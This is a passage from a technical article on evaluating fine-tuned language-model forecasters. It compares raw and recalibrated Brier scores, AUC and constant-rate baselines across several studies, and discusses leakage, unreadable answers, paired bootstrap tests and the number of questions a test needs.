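The results fit this incentive. After training, the DeepSeek model made about 220 more very good forecasts, those within about 22 percentage points of the outcome, raising their share from 23.2% to 32.8%. It also made 24 more very bad forecasts, those that missed by more than 71 points, raising their share from 7.5% to 8.5%. Phi-4's share of very good forecasts rose from 21% to 35.7%, and its share of very bad ones rose from 7.3% to 8.9%.

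More extreme forecasts evidently helped on these questions. Still, an overly cautious model could get the same benefit by moving all its forecasts further from 50% without changing their order. The study reports neither AUC nor calibration error, so it is unclear whether the benefit came from such a shift or from better judgement of individual events.

### A constant forecast known in advance

Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a 2026 article written with the forecasting company Mantic, includes a baseline that most of these studies lack, the score for giving every question the same probability. The researchers trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions and tested it on a Metaculus tournament from the second quarter of 2025. For the baseline, they used 18.8%, the share of comparable questions that had resolved "yes" in the previous quarter's tournament, so a forecaster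 could have given the same answer without knowing any of the new outcomes.

The tournament uses a logarithmic score:

100 × (1 + log₂ of the probability given to the actual outcome)

A forecast of 50% scores 0, and certainty in the right outcome scores 100.

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0 |
| Always 18.8% | 22.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, untrained | 38.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, trained | 45.8 |

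The score of 22.3 implies that about 23% of the test questions resolved "yes". Always forecasting that exact rate would have scored 22.9, so the old base rate was almost as good as the new one. Both versions of gpt-oss-120b clearly did more than repeat a base rate.

The 7.2-point gain from training could still come from correcting the overall level of the forecasts. At this base rate, a constant forecast of 37% would score about seven points lower than one of 23%, so an untrained model whose forecasts were too high by a similar amount could gain as much just by lowering them.

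One result suggests that training did more than this. In the main experiment, the model received research that Mantic's agents had collected on each question, and tools for describing when an event might happen as a mixture of scenarios, from which a program calculated the final probability. Without the research and tools, training added only three points. A model doesn't need research to learn that most events in such questions don't happen, so the larger gain in the main experiment may mean that the model learned to use the evidence better. But the untrained model may also have used the tools in a way that made its forecasts too high, leaving a larger error for training to correct.

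The trained model was also useful in combination with others. The best set of five forecasts contained two from it and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. This could mean that its forecasts reflected information that the others did not. But if the other models' forecasts were too high on average, adding lower ones would also improve the combined score. Comparing the trained model's AUC before and after training would help to decide between these explanations.

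### Carrying the training over to new subjects

A model that has learned a base rate can apply it to any subject with a similar base rate, but knowledge of what makes particular events likely may transfer much less well. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested the two separately, though on biology instead of world events. They showed models results from related experiments, then asked whether a hypothesis was true, for example that a drug reduces a gene's activity in a certain type of cell.

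Half of the hypotheses were true in each of three areas of biology, so the best constant forecast was 50%, with a Brier score of 0.25. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic that were not fine-tuned for the task reached AUCs of 0.737 and 0.752, but their Brier scores were not significantly better than 0.25. The best fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B had a Brier score of 0.177 and an AUC of 0.820. The researchers trained this version by supervised learning on the outcomes, and it outputs a probability directly instead of writing it as text. Two versions trained by reinforcement learning also beat the constant forecast in all three areas.

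Igoe and colleagues then trained the direct version on two areas and tested it on the third. Depending on the area, it kept between 26% and 70% of the Brier performance of the model trained on all three. Its calibration carried over to the new area, but its discrimination did not. On unfamiliar conversations, Llama 2 similarly lost more than half of its gain from fine-tuning. A model trained on political news could give sensible average probabilities for questions about technology without being any better at telling which of those events will happen.

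## Recalibration as the control for fine-tuning

Much of what fine-tuned models gained on questions about world events came from better calibration. An untuned model can often get the same benefit from Platt scaling, which takes almost no compute. A fair test of fine-tuning must therefore apply Platt scaling to the untuned model too, so that both models have been adjusted using past outcomes.

### The four-way comparison

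The test needs four Brier scores: one for the untuned model and one for the tuned model, each before and after recalibration. The differences between them answer separate questions:

- **Untuned to tuned, both raw:** the gain that most studies report. It mixes better discrimination with a better level and spread.
- **Untuned raw to untuned recalibrated:** what a user can gain without any fine-tuning.
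- **Untuned to tuned, both recalibrated:** what fine-tuning adds once both models have a suitable level and spread. This is the best guide to whether the tuned model judges individual questions better.
- **Tuned raw to tuned recalibrated:** how much miscalibration remains after fine-tuning.

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) reports enough scores to fill in all four cells for two fine-tuned forecasters, OpenForecaster and the Qwen3-32B model from the Future-as-Label study. The 1,614 test questions came from Metaculus and Polymarket and resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. The researchers tried both Platt scaling and isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function and can correct more complicated errors than Platt scaling can.

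The earlier Llama 2 experiment also provides four scores for the token-probability method with the larger training set on unfamiliar conversations. Its recalibrated scores benefit from a true base rate in the prompt.

| Brier score | Untuned | Untuned, recalibrated | Tuned | Tuned, recalibrated | Gain, raw | Gain, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Platt | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.010 | 0.013 |
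| Qwen3-8B and OpenForecaster, Platt | 0.185 | 0.151 | 0.157 | 0.141 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| The same, isotonic | 0.185 | 0.141 | 0.157 | 0.139 | 0.028 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3-32B and Future-as-Label, Platt | 0.158 | 0.142 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.021 | 0.004 |
| The same, isotonic | 0.158 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.134 | 0.021 | 0.003 |

Llama 2's gain from fine-tuning remains after recalibration, but most of the gain for the two Qwen models disappears. With isotonic regression alone, the untuned Qwen3-32B performs as well as its fine-tuned version, and the untuned Qwen3-8B performs much better than the unrecalibrated OpenForecaster.

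About 83% of the test questions resolved "no", so a constant forecast of a 17% chance of "yes" scores about 0.141. OpenForecaster improved from 0.185 to 0.157, which is still worse than the constant forecast.

Fine-tuning may still have helped the models rank the questions. AUC rose from 0.633 to 0.663 for the 8B model and from 0.661 to 0.677 for the 32B model, but a single AUC on this set has a standard error of about 0.02. Averaging ten answers from the untuned models raised their AUCs to 0.661 and 0.700, so one answer from a tuned model ranked the questions no better than ten averaged answers from its untuned version. The comparison may be a little unfair to OpenForecaster, which was trained with news articles in its prompts but was given none here.

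Fine-tuned models can also keep a clear lead after every model is recalibrated. Igoe and colleagues applied Platt scaling to all the models in their biology experiment. It lowered the Brier scores of the four untuned models by between 0.077 and 0.102, and those of the three tuned models by at most 0.007. The best tuned model, a version of Qwen3-30B, still led with a score of 0.171, compared with 0.200 for Claude Opus 5, and their intervals did not overlap. Recalibration removed most of the untuned models' disadvantage, but a substantial difference in discrimination remained.

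The same control works for models that give only labels. *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (2026) tests a model that judges claims about contracts. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 76.4% to 81.3%. Adjusting the untuned model's labels with a rule fitted separately for each claim, without using the contract text, raised accuracy to 78.2%. Better label frequencies could therefore account for 37% of the gain.

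Calibration error is a poor measure for comparing the four cells. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), Platt scaling often cut a version of this error from above 0.40 to below 0.03, but Brier scores stayed high.

### A calibrator that reads the question

Dai and colleagues' own method, the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator, is a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters that takes a question and another model's forecast and produces a new forecast. Because it uses the question, it can raise one forecast of 30% and lower another, whereas Platt scaling adjusts every forecast of 30% to the same value.

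Instead of a single number, it produces a distribution over possible probabilities. The simplest version is a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. The forecast is the mean of this distribution:

P(yes) = ∫ p f(p) dp = α/(α + β)

Here f(p) is the weight the distribution gives to each probability p. The logarithmic penalty used in training depends only on this mean. The mean is 60% both with α = 30 and β = 20 and with α = 3 and β = 2, although the second distribution is much wider, and a single outcome is not enough to tell which width is right.

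The researchers therefore also trained the calibrator to match human forecasts. They used the spread of individual forecasts on Metaculus and the spread of market prices over time on Polymarket. The final version combines five Beta distributions because opinion on some questions clusters around more than one value.

The training set contained 7,824 questions that resolved before April 2025. The researchers used another 1,917, which resolved between April and July, to choose the best versions of the calibrator and to fit Platt scaling. They left out sports, weather and cryptocurrency. These are the Brier scores on the 1,614 test questions:

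| Source of the original forecast | Raw | Platt | Isotonic | Calibrator, outcomes only | Calibrator, outcomes and human forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.157 | 0.139 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.135 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.169 | 0.144 | 0.143 | 0.138 | 0.136 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.174 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.135 | 0.133 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.170 | 0.145 | 0.140 | 0.138 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 | 0.142 | 0.137 | 0.135 | 0.133 |
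| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 0.151 | 0.141 | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.146 | 0.129 | 0.129 | 0.128 | 0.125 |

Every raw forecast is worse than the constant forecast. For Llama 3.3 70B, ordinary recalibration provides most of the improvement, and the full calibrator improves the score by another 0.003. Llama's final skill score is about 4%, and Claude's is 11%. The average human forecast scores 0.061, although it may include forecasts that people made later, when more news was available.

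AUC shows whether reading the question helped. Platt scaling leaves AUC unchanged, so the next table gives it only for the raw forecasts and the full calibrator.

| | AUC, raw | AUC, calibrator | ECE, raw | ECE, Platt | ECE, isotonic | ECE, calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.655 | 0.679 | 0.119 | 0.051 | 0.043 | 0.045 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.639 | 0.673 | 0.140 | 0.069 | 0.060 | 0.058 |
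| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.655 | 0.683 | 0.144 | 0.049 | 0.044 | 0.035 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.621 | 0.676 | 0.124 | 0.085 | 0.064 | 0.054 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.661 | 0.686 | 0.111 | 0.079 | 0.040 | 0.046 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.633 | 0.673 | 0.164 | 0.094 | 0.054 | 0.050 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.723 | 0.742 | 0.104 | 0.034 | 0.038 | 0.027 |

The calibrator improved the ranking for all seven models. Its calibration error was often close to that of isotonic regression, so its advantage over ordinary recalibration comes mainly from better ranking.

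When the researchers gave the calibrator only the question, without the original forecast, it still reached an AUC of 0.650, almost the same as the raw forecasts of Llama 3.3 70B. The calibrator therefore makes its own forecast, and the final result combines it with the original one. It may have learned about individual events, or just that some types of question usually resolve "no". AUCs for each type of question would help distinguish these possibilities, but the study reports only one AUC for the whole set.

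The calibrator is not a suitable control for fine-tuning because it has also learned from thousands of outcomes and can change the ranking. A fine-tuned model that fails to beat it may still have learned a lot. Platt scaling and isotonic regression are better controls because they don't take the question as input.

Dai and colleagues also present the calibrator as a more efficient alternative to fine-tuning the forecaster. With forecasts from the untuned Qwen3-8B, it scores 0.137, better than OpenForecaster's raw 0.157. But recalibrating OpenForecaster with isotonic regression removes nearly all of that lead, bringing its score to 0.139. Applying the calibrator to OpenForecaster gives a score of 0.136 and an AUC of 0.690, compared with an AUC of 0.673 when it is applied to Qwen3-8B. Fine-tuning may therefore have added some information that the calibrator could not supply.

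### Forecasting whether cancer trials finish

Recalibration can have a much larger effect than this. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) asked four models whether 675 late-stage cancer trials would finish or stop early, and 75.4% of the trials finished. Fezzi fitted Platt scaling on each half of the trials and applied it to the other half.

| | Brier, raw | Brier, scaled | AUC, raw | ECE, raw | ECE, scaled |
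|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.101 | 0.091 | 0.923 | 0.096 | 0.026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.129 | 0.123 | 0.874 | 0.064 | 0.053 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.130 | 0.125 | 0.868 | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.223 | 0.148 | 0.767 | 0.219 | 0.024 |
| Constant 84.2% | 0.193 | | 0.500 | | |

The constant forecast uses the completion rate of older trials, so a forecaster could have known it in advance. DeepSeek scores worse than this constant before scaling and much better afterwards. Scaling fits two numbers and lowers DeepSeek's score from 0.223 to slightly below 0.150, an improvement that would have looked impressive if it had come from fine-tuning.

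Scaling improved DeepSeek's Brier score by 0.075, mostly by correcting its overconfidence. DeepSeek had answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials, and scaling made these forecasts less extreme. Its average forecast of 67.3% was also about eight points too low, but this added only 0.007 to its Brier score.

The experiment is better evidence about recalibration than about forecasting, because the scores overstate the models' forecasting ability. The prompts included the number of patients enrolled. For a stopped trial, that is the number who had joined before it stopped, which partly reveals the outcome. The models had also memorized many trials. Given only the design, DeepSeek produced the exact registry number for 46% of trials and Claude for 69%. On 136 trials whose outcomes became final after November 2025, without the enrolment figure, DeepSeek's AUC was only 0.574.

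### When fine-tuning spoils the probabilities

Recalibration can also reveal a gain that does not show in raw scores. In *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*, Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 7B to classify texts, for example to decide whether a film review was positive or negative. The models' token probabilities raise the same problem in classification as in forecasting.

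The table shows Llama's average logarithmic penalty followed by its error rate, each divided by the same measure for a constant forecast. A value of 1 means Llama did no better than the constant forecast, and lower is better.

| Training examples | Untuned | Recalibrated only | Fine-tuned only | Fine-tuned and recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.80 / 0.54 | 0.80 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 0.18 | 0.60 / 0.18 |
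| 512 | 0.80 / 0.54 | 0.78 / 0.55 | 0.68 / 0.15 | 0.33 / 0.15 |

Fine-tuning on 32 examples cut Llama's errors by two-thirds, but it also made the model much too confident in its remaining mistakes, which raised the raw penalty on its probabilities from 0.80 to 1.00. Recalibration corrected the overconfidence without changing any decisions. Comparing only the raw penalties would have made fine-tuning look like a failure.

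Untuned models needed their probabilities adjusted in both level and spread. After fine-tuning, adjusting the spread alone worked best, which suggests that training had corrected the level but made the models overconfident.

The correction must come from examples that the model has not trained on. A model fits its own training examples so closely that it looks well calibrated on them, and a correction fitted there would change nothing. Estienne and colleagues avoid this without giving up any training data:

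1. Fine-tune the model on 70% of the examples.
2. Fit the correction on its answers to the other 30%.
3. Fine-tune the original model again, this time on all the examples.
4. Apply the correction from step 2 to the new model.

Fine-tuning does not always cause overconfidence. In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026), a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model predicted what users would like with a calibration error of only 0.0056, so recalibrating it would have barely changed its score.

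### Using the model's internal scores

Researchers have also tried to get better probabilities from a model's internal scores. In an early example with Llama, Giovannotti and Gammerman (*Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering*, 2024) used Llama 2 7B's scores for "Yes" and "No" on questions about Wikipedia passages. They fitted a Venn–Abers predictor on 2,541 questions and tested it on another 10,156.

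For each new question, this method runs isotonic regression twice, once as if the answer were "no" and once as if it were "yes". If the two runs give probabilities of 60% and 70%, the method combines them as 0.7/(1 − 0.6 + 0.7), or 64%. A wide gap indicates too little evidence to set the probability precisely. The corrected forecasts had a low calibration error under most settings, and AUC stayed about the same.

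In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to estimate from a model's internal activations whether its answer to an open-ended forecasting question would be right. They did not change the model's weights.

| | AUC, stated confidence | AUC, probe | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.758 | 0.756 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
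| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.691 | 0.783 | 0.255 | 0.102 |

Eternis-Forecaster, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to forecast, was right 70% of the time when it stated 93% confidence. The probe was better calibrated but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so Platt scaling of the stated confidence might have worked just as well. The researchers did not make that comparison for forecasts, but in a similar one for mathematics, isotonic regression gave one trained model a lower calibration error (0.125) than the probe did (0.143).

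The probes for the two GLM models, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also had higher AUCs. The models had sometimes already written an answer or a probability in their reasoning, which the probes could detect, so the researchers repeated the comparison without those cases. The gain in AUC was then 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air, with a 95% interval of 0.069 to 0.149. For GLM-4.7-Flash it was 0.055, and the interval included zero. GLM-4.5-Air's activations therefore seem to contain information about its accuracy that no recalibration of its stated confidence could recover.

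### When recalibration fails

A correction fitted on too few questions can make forecasts worse. Recalibrating the untuned Qwen2.5 7B on 32 film reviews raised its logarithmic penalty from 0.32 to 0.43, while using 512 reviews lowered it to 0.20. Estimating a base rate also introduces error. If a forecaster uses the average outcome of n past questions as a constant forecast, sampling error adds b(1 − b)/n to the expected Brier score, where b is the base rate. At a base rate of 30%, that is 0.0042 with 50 questions, which is more than the total gain of either Qwen forecaster after recalibration with isotonic regression. With 1,000 questions it is 0.0002.

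The forecasting system in *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) leaves outside forecasts unchanged until at least 150 questions have resolved. Using a standard correction instead of a fitted one is risky. In a test reported in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), multiplying every forecast's log-odds by √3, which turns 70% into 81%, worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

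A correction can also fail when the base rate changes. Dai and colleagues applied the corrections they had fitted on Metaculus and Polymarket to 3,208 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market:

| Kalshi questions | Brier score | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, raw | 0.238 | 0.651 | 0.097 |
| Platt | 0.251 | 0.651 | 0.148 |
| Isotonic | 0.244 | 0.651 | 0.141 |
| Future-as-Label | 0.258 | 0.638 | 0.159 |
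| Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator | 0.228 | 0.658 | 0.059 |
| Qwen3-8B, raw | 0.258 | 0.609 | 0.116 |
| Platt | 0.258 | 0.609 | 0.146 |
| Isotonic | 0.258 | 0.608 | 0.152 |
| OpenForecaster | 0.244 | 0.632 | 0.093 |
| Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator | 0.235 | 0.620 | 0.061 |

Both simple corrections raised the calibration error. If only 17% of the Kalshi questions had resolved "yes", forecasts adjusted to that rate should have had a Brier score of about 0.14, so Kalshi's base rate was probably much higher. The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B had the same problem and did worse than its untuned version. OpenForecaster did better than its untuned version on all three measures. Fitting a new correction on some resolved Kalshi questions would make both comparisons fairer.

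A single correction may not suit every kind of question, even within one test. The system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tended to be overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on questions from an economic database. The paper's version of Platt scaling adds a separate shift for each source, with a penalty that keeps the shifts small. In a four-way comparison, both the untuned and tuned models would need these shifts, and AUC should be calculated separately for each source.

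Recalibration is of limited use when forecasts are stuck at 0% or 100%. If a model gives 100% to both a near-certain event and a doubtful one, recalibration gives both the same new probability. Giovannotti and Gammerman's method performed poorly with settings that pushed Llama 2's probabilities towards the extremes. Step-by-step reasoning can also push token probabilities towards the extremes. After writing out its reasoning, Llama 3.3 70B had a Brier score of 0.265 for token-probability forecasts and 0.157 for stated ones, although the AUCs were almost identical.

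Asking the model several times and averaging its answers can restore some of the missing detail. When Fezzi ran the same prompt six times on 150 trials, DeepSeek's answers switched between 0% and 100% on 21% of them. The averages for these trials would fall between those extremes, so recalibration could treat them differently from trials on which DeepSeek never changed its answer.

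## Running a comparison that can show a real gain

The four-way comparison can separate better judgement from better calibration only if its four scores are reliable. Leaked outcomes, unreadable answers or a small test set can each produce a 0.01 difference in score between two equally good models, about as large as most of the gains that remained after recalibration. The six steps below prevent these errors, then test whether a gain also appears on different questions.

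### Fix the questions and publish the base rates

Before running any model, the researcher divides the questions into a training set, a validation set for choices such as the threshold, and a test set for the final scores. They then publish the share of "yes" outcomes in each. Readers need the test figure to calculate the constant forecast. They can use the training figure to check whether a model could have gained simply by learning how often events happen.

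A comparison needs separate scores for each kind of question. In the Polymarket test by Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.149 on geopolitics and 0.274 on science and technology. Replacing a fifth of all the questions, taken from science and technology, with geopolitics questions would improve its average by 0.025, as much as switching to the 32-billion-parameter version did.

The mix of base rates also determines which skills most improve the average Brier score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 50 questions with an even chance of "yes" and 50 with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but answers 50% on the even-chance questions averages 0.125. Another who knows only the 5% base rate for the rare events but scores 0.15 on the even-chance questions averages about 0.10, which is better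 because lower scores are better.

Questions written from news reports after the event can reveal their answers. One asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would think to ask unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on questions like these without giving it any news. It reached more than 80% accuracy on yes/no questions, compared with 55% on questions from Metaculus. A fine-tuned Llama could learn the same shortcuts, which would improve its AUC as well as its Brier score. Training a small model on the questions alone takes little compute and can show whether a dataset contains such shortcuts.

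### Keep the outcomes out of the test

A model's training data may include the outcome of any question that resolved before the data ended. Developers' stated cutoff dates are only a rough guide to when that was. GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023, and its responses denied any knowledge of later events. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date for a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November, although earlier reports could also explain that answer. For an open-weight model, the release date is a safer limit because the weights do not change after release. Chandak and colleagues used this limit for Qwen3, which has no official cutoff.

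Fine-tuning adds a second cutoff, because training questions can reveal the answers to test questions. For example, a training question about who won an election can reveal who won the party's primary. Turtel and colleagues prevented this in their 2025 study of outcome-based training by making every forecast date in the test set later than the last resolution date in the training set.

A forecaster can sometimes infer a question's answer from the fact that it has already resolved. One published set contained only questions that had resolved by January 2024, yet it included "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" That question could have resolved so early only if the answer was "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the set had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% of another set was trivial for the same reason. Using only questions whose original deadline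 has passed avoids this problem.

Web searches are a larger problem. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched for pages about 393 resolved Metaculus questions, limiting the results to pages from before each question opened. The results still included at least one page with major information from after that date for 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo. For a question about North Korean missile launches, the filter let through a database first published in 2017 but updated until 2023. Another page was an old article with a newer headline in its "related articles" box.

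These pages can make a model look far better than it is. On 93 questions, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.244 without pages, 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with leaky pages.

Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, measured the same effect by saving search results while questions were still open and repeating the searches after they had resolved. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash then made forecasts for 60 questions from each set of results:

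| Search results | Questions with the outcome all but stated | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily, saved before the outcome | 10% | 0.224 |
| Serper, date-filtered afterwards | 43% | 0.194 |
| Tavily, date-filtered afterwards | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, date-filtered afterwards | 92% | 0.080 |

The 10% for the saved results consists mostly of false alarms and facts that were already public.

Even a small leak matters because the Brier score depends on the square of the error. If leaked information moves a forecast a fraction w of the way to the actual outcome, the error becomes 1 − w times the original and the Brier score becomes (1 − w)² times the original, so moving halfway removes 75% of the score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, derive this rule and test it by planting leaks. They trained two copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the same text, except that one copy's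 documents stated the outcomes of forecasting questions. One document per question improved that copy's Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063.

Filtering by content helps but misses some leaks. In an audit for *OracleProto*, a 2026 forecasting benchmark, 1.37% of the search results that passed its filter stated a later fact. If a model read 50 results per question and the leaks fell at random, about half the questions would have at least one leak.

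Giving both models the same leaky pages does not make the comparison fair. If fine-tuning has made one model better at using news articles, that model will also gain more from an article that contains the answer. The safest method is to save the pages before the questions resolve and give both models the same saved copies. The choice of search service also changed Gemini's Brier score by up to 0.043 in tests by Tao and colleagues, more than the 0.027 gap between the best and worst of their four main models.

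A popular check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that better scores on the earlier questions don't prove leakage. They tested five leading models only on questions that had resolved after the models' cutoffs, and four still did significantly better on the older half, by up to 0.061, because they knew more about the world as it was shortly before the events in that half.

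Another check for memorization is to ask a model about past outcomes without giving it any evidence, but an AUC above 0.5 does not prove that the model remembers them. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth had been above 2% in that quarter. A model whose training text ended in 2011 reached an AUC of 0.60 on later quarters, which it could not have known about. The fair baseline is therefore the AUC of a model whose training text ends before the outcomes being tested.

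### Decide in advance how to score unreadable answers

Models sometimes leave out the probability or run out of space before giving it. In *AMEL*, a 2026 study of how earlier messages affect models' judgements, 28.4% of Qwen3 30B's answers were unreadable, compared with 0.05% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's. The measured effect ranged from almost nothing (−0.025 standard deviations) to −0.32 standard deviations, depending on how the researchers filled in the missing answers.

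The way unreadable answers are scored can make fine-tuning appear to improve forecasts when it has only taught the model to follow the answer format. Suppose an untuned model gives unreadable answers to 10% of questions, its fine-tuned version gives none, and both average 0.20 on their readable answers. If an unreadable answer scores 1, the worst possible Brier score, the untuned model averages 0.28 overall and fine-tuning appears to gain 0.08. If it scores 0.25, the untuned model averages 0.205 and the apparent gain shrinks to 0.005.

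In the 2025 study, Turtel and colleagues used the harsh rule during training, to encourage readable answers, and the mild rule for the final scores. *Forecast-Dojo*, a 2026 benchmark, also treats an unusable answer as an equal probability for every outcome, and it reports failures separately. But on yes-or-no questions this gives a score of 0.25, which is still a heavy penalty when few events happen. At a base rate of 17%, always forecasting 17% scores 0.14, so replacing unusable answers with the training set's base rate is closer to neutral.

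Dropping the unreadable answers is riskier, because they may come from the harder questions. In the test by Li and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had usable forecasts for only 1,152 of the later questions, while the other models had about 1,500, so they compared each pair of models only on questions that both had answered. That comparison is a useful addition to the score on the full set.

In *Hearsay or Fact?*, a 2026 study of how models update probabilities, the researchers repeat a failed prompt once and record the answer as missing if it fails again. They also recalculate the result with every missing answer set to the value least favourable to their conclusion. This makes little difference when failures are rare. For example, at most 0.27% of answers were missing for any version of gpt-oss-120b that Turtel and colleagues trained, so the missing answers could change that version's Brier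 score by no more than 0.0027.

### Make every choice on the validation set

The researcher should use only the validation set to choose the prompt, the threshold, the recalibration and the stopping point for training. Otherwise they will partly select for luck. If 37 prompts are equally good and their measurement errors are independent, the one that scores best will appear about two standard errors better than it is.

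Chandak and colleagues used 207 questions from *The Guardian* to make their design choices and did not look at the test scores until the end. Their test questions came from five other news outlets, so the model could not benefit from learning one newspaper's habits.

Each model needs its own threshold and recalibration. Tuning just the threshold raised a fine-tuned Llama's accuracy on Reddit discussions by 3.5 percentage points. If the fine-tuned model's threshold were tuned while the original's stayed at 50%, a gain of that size could appear even if fine-tuning had not improved the forecasts.

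### Compare the models question by question

Some questions are hard for every model, so average scores vary a lot from one test set to another. Comparing two models on the same questions removes much of that variation. In the Polymarket test, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.183 (95% interval 0.173 to 0.193) and Opus 4.6 scored 0.192 (0.181 to 0.203). The intervals overlap, but Opus 4.6 was significantly worse when Li and colleagues compared the two models question by question.

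A paired bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in such a difference:

1. For each question, subtract the original model's squared error from the new model's. If each model answered several times, average its squared errors first.
2. Put questions about the same event into one group.
3. Draw groups at random, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original set, and average the differences.
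4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the averages is the confidence interval.

Repeated answers to the same question do not count as extra questions. Turtel and colleagues collected five answers to each of 965 questions and kept all five together when they resampled. Treating the 4,825 answers as independent could have made their interval too narrow by a factor of up to √5, or about 2.2.

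Related questions cause a similar problem. If questions come in groups of m and the differences within a group have correlation ρ, then n questions are equivalent to only n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.3, 1,000 questions are equivalent to about 455. Tao and colleagues avoid this by allowing only one question per event, while Zhang and Stadie group their questions by source and month.

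Grouping cannot help if one event affects the whole test. Suppose an election is a toss-up, and its result will change the chance of "yes" on every other question to either two thirds or one third. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever the result. Another who bets on one result by always answering two thirds scores 0.22 if that result happens and 0.33 if it doesn't. The second forecaster scores worse on average but still beats the first half the time, even with thousands of questions. Paleka and colleagues give a similar example with biased coins and recommend testing on several separate periods, each with its own forecast date.

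The bootstrap also treats the fine-tuned model as fixed. A second training run would produce a slightly different model, so supporting a claim about the training method requires several runs.

### How many questions the test needs

The required number depends on the size of the gain and on how much the paired differences vary:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation / gain)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning the test would detect a real gain of this size four times out of five. With a standard deviation of 0.15, detecting a gain of 0.01 requires (2.8 × 0.15 / 0.01)² = 1,764 questions.

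Nechepurenko and Shuvalov give smaller numbers for their own benchmark:

| True gain in Brier score | Two-sided test | Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, one-sided test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 7,056 | 5,567 |
| 0.01 | 1,764 | 1,392 |
| 0.02 | 441 | 348 |
| 0.03 | 196 | 155 |

They use the same standard deviation but test only for improvement, so their critical value is 1.645 instead of 1.96. A two-sided test suits fine-tuning better because fine-tuning can also make forecasts worse.

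If two forecasts for a question differ by g and the true probability is q, the difference between their squared errors has a standard deviation of 2g√(q(1 − q)). At q = 50% this equals g, so a standard deviation of 0.15 corresponds to two forecasters who typically disagree by 15 percentage points. That figure is also realistic for fine-tuning. Training gpt-oss-120b on the Brier score produced a gain with a 95% interval of 0.012 to 0.031 on 965 questions, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.15.

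Many published tests are too small to reliably detect the differences they report. With 200 questions, a test can reliably detect only gains of about 0.03 or more. If the questions come in the groups of five described above, detecting a gain of 0.01 takes about 3,900 questions instead of 1,764.

### Change the base rate and reverse the questions

A model that has only learned to give lower forecasts will do badly on data where the event is more common. In the earlier example, 30 of the 100 discussions ended in an attack. The next table adds a set in which half end in an attack, assuming that both the discussions that end in an attack and those that stay civil otherwise look the same as before.

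| Brier score | 30% end in an attack | 50% end in an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts (60% / 40%) | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Lowered forecasts (40% / 20%) | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Better-informed model (50% / 10%) | 0.17 | 0.22 |

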